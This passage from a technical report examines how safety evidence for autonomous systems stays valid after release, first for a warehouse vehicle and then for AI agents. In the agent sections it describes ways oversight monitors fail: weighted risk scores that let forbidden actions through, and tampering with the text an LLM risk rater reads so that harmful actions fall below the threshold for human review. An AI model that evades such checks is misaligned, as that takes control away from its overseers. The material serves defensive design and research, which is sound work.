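The case against advance approval is that the authority examines a promise to test instead of the test results. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. The manufacturer collects the data, runs the tests and benefits if the component passes. If the pass mark is too low or the test data are out of date, nobody outside the company may notice until after release.

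The case against freezing is that known faults stay in service until a fix is approved. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper for a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients. It does not measure the delay. The argument is still sound for any fault that is already causing harm, because a frozen version is no safer than it was when approved and still contains the fault.

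Suppose a hundred vehicles each drive 4,000 hours a year, and one of them touches a person every 100,000 vehicle-hours on average, or four times a year. An update should halve this rate, but a conventional review takes six months. Waiting for the review would therefore lead to one additional contact on average.

Under a change plan, the manufacturer could install the update immediately. Suppose the plan's tests let through a harmful update 5% of the time, monitoring reveals the harm after a month, and the manufacturer then restores the old version. The good updates save 0.95 contacts on average. The harmful ones cancel this gain only if they make contacts about 58 times as frequent. If the harm takes the full six months to detect, they cancel it by making contacts about 10 times as frequent.

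On these figures, advance approval is the better choice when something outside the update limits the harm it can do, somebody detects that harm quickly, and the vehicle can return to the old version. The 5 m guard helps limit the harm in open aisles but not at blind corners, where a bad update could easily multiply the contacts by ten. The calculation assumes that the conventional review would have caught every harmful update, which makes freezing look better than it is. It also counts all contacts equally, so whichever choice causes worse injuries looks better than it is.

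The site can also restrict how it uses the vehicles, even when the software is frozen. While the repaired crawl fallback awaits approval, the site can require staff to press the emergency stop after any suspected contact, or take the vehicles out of the aisles where people walk. An authority can make this easier by approving a list of emergency restrictions in advance. Each restriction still needs analysis, because needless braking can also cause accidents, but one that stops the vehicle in a tested way needs much less evidence than a new model.

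The approaches can also apply to different parts of the same vehicle. The guard and the brake control seldom need to change, and all the other arguments depend on them, so the manufacturer should freeze them and seek approval for each new version. A change plan suits retraining of the risk estimator, with pass marks relative to the first approved version and a fresh set of staged encounters for each update. The threshold can change under an approved rule, within approved limits. If a site's operator asks for an upper limit of 0.006, the manufacturer has to apply again, even if the vehicle has spent a year at 0.005 without touching anyone.

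## Keeping the safety evidence valid after release

Brakes wear, racks move and staff change after an authority has approved the warehouse vehicle, even if the software stays the same. The manufacturer therefore has to decide in advance which changes invalidate a claim in the assurance case, and what the vehicle should do when one occurs.

### Setting expiry conditions

The procedure has six steps:

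1. List the assumptions behind each claim in the assurance case.
2. For each assumption, choose a measurement that would reveal that it has become false. If there is none, set a date on which the claim lapses unless somebody has checked it.
3. Work out from the argument the value at which the claim stops being true.
4. Set an earlier warning value that leaves time to respond.
5. Name the response: tighten the threshold, restrict where or how the vehicle drives, switch to the fallback, or seek new approval.
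6. State what evidence restores the claim and who decides that it is sufficient.

| Assumption | Measurement | The claim lapses when | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard can stop the vehicle within 5 m | Brake test at the start of each shift | The guard's formula, with the measured braking, requires more than 5 m | Restrict: lower the top speed |
| The risk estimates are accurate | Predicted and recorded near misses at each corner | A month brings twice as many as predicted | Tighten: halve the top of the range to 0.0025 |
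| The vehicle's sensors miss about 1% of people at corners | Comparison with cameras in the building | They miss 11 or more of 500 people in a week | Restrict: crawl at every blind corner |
| The map of blind corners is correct | Comparison of the map with the vehicle's scans | A rack has moved | Fall back: crawl until a supervisor has checked the map |
| The software is the approved version | Checksum when the vehicle starts | The checksum differs | Do not drive; restore the old version or seek new approval |

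The response has to depend on which assumption failed. If every estimate is half the true risk, halving the threshold compensates for the error. But if the sensors miss a person, the estimate may be close to zero, below every permitted threshold, so lowering the threshold does not help. The vehicle then has to slow to a crawl at the corner regardless of the estimate.

Warning values depend on how fast the equipment deteriorates. If the other assumptions hold, the 5 m guard needs braking of at least 1.63 m/s². If the brakes lose at most 0.03 m/s² a week and a repair takes two weeks, the site has to order the repair when a test shows 1.69 m/s². A missing measurement should count as a failed one, because otherwise a site could keep relying on its safety claim by skipping the brake test.

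### Choosing an indicator that reacts in time

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit that shows whether a safety claim still holds. For the vehicle, the number of contacts with people is far too slow an indicator because contacts are rare. A fleet of a hundred vehicles that touches four people a year averages one contact a quarter. At that rate, an alarm set at four contacts in a quarter would go off by chance in about 2% of quarters. If the contact rate doubled, the alarm would take seven quarters on average to go off, and by then the vehicles would have touched about 14 people.

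The number of people the vehicle's sensors miss is a better indicator. Suppose cameras in the building record 500 people a week at blind corners, and the sensors normally miss five of them. An alarm set at 11 misses a week would go off by chance in only about 1.3% of weeks, or once every year and a half. If the miss rate tripled, the alarm would have an 88% chance of going off in the first week. If the rate doubled, the alarm would take about two and a half weeks on average.

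The indicator needs to include the number of people as well as misses, because five misses among only 100 people in a week would be a bad sign. Dust can hide the same people from both the cameras and the vehicle, so a few staff could carry location tags for one shift a month as an independent check.

### Connecting the assurance case to the data

An ordinary assurance case is a document, and a person has to notice when an indicator contradicts it. In a dynamic assurance case, software links the indicators to the claims and re-evaluates them as data arrive.

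*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, which gives the target of one sideways runway excursion per million taxi operations, develops the idea for an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network such as TaxiNet can steer the aircraft by using camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline. The paper's approach attaches indicators to the safety barriers and uses the measurements to revise the risk assessment.

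In a hypothetical example, the approved assessment assumes that the network lets the aircraft drift too far in 1 of 10,000 operations, and that a separate monitor then fails to stop the aircraft in 1 of 200 cases. The combined risk is 0.5 runway excursions per million operations, which meets the target. After 50,000 operations, the log contains 15 large drifts instead of the expected five. If the assumed rate were correct, that many would occur in only about 1 in 4,000 such periods. The revised risk is 0.0003 × 0.005, or 1.5 excursions per million operations, so the safety claim no longer holds, even though no aircraft has left the runway.

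The same log provides much less evidence about the monitor. If the monitor stopped the aircraft all 15 times, its failure rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The figure of 1 in 200 is still based on tests from before release, and a dynamic case should show which of its numbers come from operation.

*ACCESS*, an engineering method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, links the assurance case to design models, hazard analyses and formal proofs so that a program can evaluate the case during development and in operation. Their case study is an autonomous underwater vehicle. Such vehicles particularly need this because radio barely penetrates seawater and nobody ashore can reliably withdraw a permission. If a thruster weakens, the vehicle itself has to determine that it can no longer avoid obstacles at its current speed, and then slow down or surface.

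As with thresholds, software may withdraw a claim by itself if engineers have analysed the response, but it should not be able to add one. No indicator can reveal a hazard that the engineers left out of the assurance case, so a person still has to read the incident reports.

### Updating estimates when the situation is uncertain

A single failure rate for a learned component can hide the conditions in which it performs badly. *CUBICS* therefore divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and counts successes and failures separately for each. In its evaluation, it estimates the success rate using Laplace's rule of succession, as in the bow-tie calculation. The method reports an uncertainty of 2/(trials + 2), which shrinks with more trials.

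The researchers applied it to a neural network that detects people in photographs taken from cars:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

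Only 22 of the 24,650 people behind the overall figure appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so the large total makes the figure look more precise than it is. An engineer who saw the last row could restrict the system in fog until there was more data. When the researchers recombined the situations, weighting each by how often it occurred, the detection rate stayed at 65.3%, but its uncertainty was about 21 times as large as in the pooled count.

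In operation, it may be unclear which situation the system is in. *CUBICS* then splits each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the situation is clear air with probability 0.8 and dust with probability 0.2, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in clear air and 0.2 of a failure in dust.

This split is simple, but it can erase the difference in detection rates that the method is meant to find. Suppose the warehouse vehicle detects 99% of people in clear air and 80% in dust, and its dust sensor is so poor that every reading gives a probability of 0.8 for clear air and 0.2 for dust. Of 10,000 people, the vehicle meets 8,000 in clear air and 2,000 in dust, and it detects 9,520 in total. The split assigns 80% of both the people and the detections to clear air and 20% to dust, so the estimated detection rate is 95.2% in both conditions. Separating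 the two rates requires readings that clearly distinguish clear air from dust.

Over 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates for eight situations converged on the true rates, and the margins stayed wider for the rare situations. The evaluation did not test the split, because the situation was always known in the simulation.

A separate test deliberately mislabelled clear-day results, which made the estimates for bad weather more optimistic, especially where there were few data. *CUBICS* concludes that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not produce falsely precise estimates. Its own formula suggests otherwise for fog. If only 1% of the clear-day results are wrongly labelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for that situation becomes less accurate, rising from 25% to 51%, while its uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030.

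The method also gives every observation the same weight, however old, which the researchers acknowledge is a problem. If a camera misses 1% of 10,000 people and then, as its lens ages, 5% of the next 1,000, the estimated miss rate is still only 1.4%. Using just the latest 1,000 people would give 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A designer can keep both estimates and treat the claim as no longer valid when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

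### Logging decisions for replay

After a contact, investigators need to find out why the vehicle drove on. Suppose the risk estimate was 0.0021 and the threshold fell from 0.0024 to 0.001 within the same tenth of a second. Whether the vehicle broke its response requirement depends on which threshold the software used, and investigators cannot determine that from a log that records time only to the nearest second.

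The log therefore has to contain everything that could have changed the decision:

- the sensor readings, or a reference to a stored copy with a checksum;
- the versions of the software, the learned model, the map and the settings;
- the values kept from earlier, such as the lowest threshold of the past hour and the time left in a crawl;
- the estimate, the threshold in force, the decision and the order in which the software produced them;
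- any random numbers that the software used.

Engineers can test the log before they need it by feeding a sample of records into the same software version on another computer and checking that it makes the same decisions. If it does not, something that affects the decisions is missing from the log. They can also run a new version on the old records to find where its decisions first differ, although the records cannot show what would have happened after that.

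The numbers take little space, since ten 200-byte records a second add up to 58 MB in an eight-hour shift. Raw scanner and camera data are much larger, so a site might keep them only for the minute around each near miss. That would leave out encounters with people the vehicle did not notice, so the site should also keep some minutes chosen at random.

### Using hours from one threshold to support another

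A detailed log shows how much of the experience at one threshold applies to another. For example, if a vehicle has driven 10,000 hours at a threshold of 0.001, a threshold of 0.005 would have changed its behavior only in the windows where its risk estimate fell between the two. The log contains no outcomes of normal driving for those windows.

Even if very few windows fall between the two thresholds, they may determine whether the change in threshold is acceptable. If one 5 s window in 10,000 falls there, the 10,000-hour log contains 720 of them. At an average risk of 0.002 per window, driving on in all of them would cause about 1.4 contacts, or 14 in 100,000 hours. That is too many for a site that tolerates one contact in 100,000 hours, even though both thresholds would have led to the same decision in 99.99% of the logged windows.

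Even the matching windows may not carry over completely, because pickers used to a vehicle that slows down early may step out more readily in front of one that doesn't.

Evidence from hours at 0.005 has a different weakness, because the update rule selected those hours. The threshold reaches 0.005 only after ten hours without a near miss. Suppose vehicles log equal hours at two sites, and near misses occur at random, every 10 hours on average at the busy site and every 100 hours at the quiet one. Vehicles then spend 37% of their time at 0.005 at the busy site and 90% at the quiet one, so about 71% of the combined hours at 0.005 come from the quiet site. A year without contact at 0.005 may reflect where and when the vehicle used that threshold more than the effect of the threshold itself. Analysts should compare hours from the same site, with similar traffic.

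### Applying the procedure to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it carry out a task in several steps, such as searching records, running programs or sending messages. Its permissions can depend on the estimated risk of each action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent acts alone. Otherwise, a person must approve the action.

Evidence about agents goes out of date easily. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) calls this evidence decay and identifies three common causes, which are changes to the agent's memory or the documents it retrieves, to a tool's version or interface, and to the agent's surroundings and workload. The agent may still pass every pre-release test after such a change. Of the 262 papers in the review, 105 mainly concern how agents behave and only 14 concern whether evidence remains valid over time.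 A single reviewer selected the papers, and the counts do not measure their quality, but the difference is large.

Mirto and colleagues also argue that monitoring needs explicit conditions under which earlier evidence expires. Without them, a monitor can report that something has changed, but nobody can tell whether the agent is still adequately validated. For an agent that prepares medication orders in a hospital, the conditions could look like this:

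| Assumption | Measurement | The claim lapses when | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's medication list is current | Version of the list | It changes after the agent has read it | Restrict: no order until the agent has read the new list |
| The agent is the one that engineers tested | Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Any of them changes | Fall back: drafts only until engineers repeat the tests |
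| A clinician can review orders in time | Length of the queue | The expected wait exceeds the deadline | Fall back: hold the order |
| Few harmful orders get a low risk score | Clinicians check a random sample of low-scoring orders | The sample contains more than the limit allows | Tighten: lower the score at which review is compulsory |

The sample has to include orders that the agent was allowed to place alone. If clinicians look only at orders with high scores, they never find the harmful ones that scored low.

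### Conditions that a good score cannot offset

A common design adds several risk signals together into one score. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) criticises this design and proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules that determine how evidence changes an agent's permissions. Certain conditions are mandatory, including fresh information, an approved component and an available reviewer. If any of these conditions is unmet or unknown, the agent is not allowed to act, however good the other signals are. Depending on the condition, it must try again, use another component, ask a person, wait or stop.

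A weighted score can allow an action even when one signal detects a danger with complete certainty. In an example based on a vendor's published settings, three signals have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the software refuses an action when the total reaches 0.6. A danger that triggers only the first signal scores at most 0.45, so the action is allowed. Zabolotnii proves that, for signals that are either 0 or 1, the score makes the same decisions as separate conditions exactly when the refusal limit is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. Any one signal is then enough to refuse the action.

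He tested the rules on constructed file changes by a coding agent. Of 87 forbidden changes, 63 required blocking and 24 required human review. The score with the published settings allowed 56 of the 63 and all 24 that required review. The separate conditions allowed none of the 63 but 7 of the 24. After he extended the detectors to cover those seven, the conditions allowed none of the forbidden changes. They also refused 2 of 87 harmless changes. A score with the best settings, chosen afterwards, made the same decisions.

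The perfect result did not hold on new cases. A language model from another company wrote 124 further cases without seeing the detectors, and the conditions admitted 35 of the 79 forbidden changes among them. Some of these were faults in the test or outside the detectors' intended scope. Of the 62 that remained, the conditions still admitted 16, or 26%. The best score admitted the same cases, because combining signals differently cannot make up for a missing detector.

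A contract must also track earlier steps. An approval applies only to the versions of the information, rules, component and proposed action that the reviewer saw, and it lapses if any of them changes before the agent acts. In 18 sequences written to test such rules, the full contract produced the intended decision every time. A version that checked only the current state did so in 12, and one that accepted outdated approvals did so in 13. These sequences test whether the program follows its specification, and Zabolotnii does not treat them as a measure of reliability.

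The last test simulated an agent that merges changes into shared code. Two sessions of the same language model labelled 72 attempted actions and agreed on all of them. The contract matched every label, and so did a separately written conventional system with the same memory and checks. The experiment therefore supports using versioned evidence and expiring approvals, but not preferring this contract over another system that uses both.

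### Inferring hidden risk from behaviour

Software can directly check the conditions in such a contract. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that infers risks it cannot observe. The monitor treats the AI system as a black box and attributes its risk to the data, the hardware and the model, each of which has a risk budget.

In each cycle, the monitor predicts the system's next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one is, estimates which source could explain the surprise, and chooses an intervention. It then updates its own model and its policy for choosing interventions.

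The worked example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The monitor assigns a probability of 0.96 to a cautious answer, but the assistant confidently states, without citing a source, that two drugs need no special monitoring. The surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.22, above the limit of 2.5 that triggers further investigation. The monitor then estimates the probability of elevated risk at 0.977 for the data, 0.011 for the hardware and 0.036 for the model. Only the data probability exceeds its limit, so the monitor disables a dubious document source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. The monitor's own model predicts that the data probability will fall to 0.02.

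All these numbers are assumptions. Banerjee and Raju report no experiments, but they prove many theorems under stated conditions. Under one theorem, all three risks stay within budget for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ if each violation has a probability of at most δ/(3T) at each step, including any error in the monitor's estimate of that probability. For δ = 0.05 and 100 steps, that limit is about 0.00017. Confirming a rate that low for one source at one step would take about 18,000 independent cases without a violation, and nobody could simply count violations because the true risks are hidden. Another theorem limits how long the monitor takes to detect a lasting change in risk, but it assumes that the monitor already knows the new trend and uses it from the moment the change begins.

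Continual learning can also make the evidence about the monitor itself out of date. If an assistant's answers deteriorate gradually, the monitor might learn to predict the worse answers and stop treating them as anomalies. Running a frozen copy of the prediction model alongside the learning one would reveal this drift.

Banerjee and Raju suggest a sensible way to test the monitor. Engineers would deliberately degrade one source at a time, such as the data, and check that that source's rating rises while the others stay stable. They would then measure detection delays and false alarms, and compare the interventions with doing nothing. Until someone does this, the monitor's ratings are better for deciding what people should investigate than for granting permissions.

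### What carries over from vehicles to agents

Expiry conditions, random samples, version records and independent limits work for agents. For an agent, the equivalent of the guard is a restriction outside the language model. If an interface does not give an agent permission to delete records, the agent cannot delete them through that interface, whatever its risk score.

An agent has no equivalent of the guard's distance. Engineers could calculate 5 m from the vehicle's speed, reaction time and brakes, but there is usually no equation for how close an agent is to causing harm, and no quantity that shrinks steadily as it gets closer. Two permitted actions can be harmful in combination, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message to a customer. The monitor therefore has to judge the whole sequence of actions, and Mirto and colleagues make such sequences, rather than single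 outputs, the main object of validation. There are too many possible sequences for engineers to test more than a sample.

Sometimes the risk estimator is itself a language model, which, unlike a laser scanner, can be influenced by the text it reads. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a language model rated each action out of 10, and the software held every action rated 3 or higher for a person to decide. When the researchers tampered with the text the model read, its average rating for a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating was below 3 in 12 of 30 runs. He therefore allows a learned component's judgment to reduce an agent's freedom but never to waive a mandatory check.

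Language models also complicate replay, because the same input can produce different answers and a provider may withdraw the version that made the original decision. Zabolotnii could rerun his programs on the saved labels but could not reproduce the sessions that had generated them, because the exact model versions and settings were unavailable. An agent's log therefore has to store the estimator's output as well as its input, so that investigators can check what the rest of the system did with that output even if they cannot generate it again.

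Stopping is also less useful for an agent than for a vehicle. A stationary vehicle does no further damage in most situations, but stopping an agent doesn't recall the messages it has sent, and halting it halfway through a database update can leave the records inconsistent. A designer can calculate how many actions an agent will take before the monitor raises an alarm, much like a vehicle's stopping distance. If an agent sends 20 messages a minute and the monitor takes 3 minutes to assess a sequence, 60 messages go out before the alarm. Holding each message for 5 minutes would let the monitor stop all 60. If an action can't be delayed or reversed, it needs approval beforehand.

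Waiting can also cause harm. Zabolotnii points out that a system that refuses to act whenever a check fails may delay a patient's care. The hospital therefore has to specify how to care for the patient while an order is on hold, such as by continuing the current prescription or calling the doctor on duty. If neither is safe for a particular drug, the agent should only draft orders for it, and a clinician should place them.
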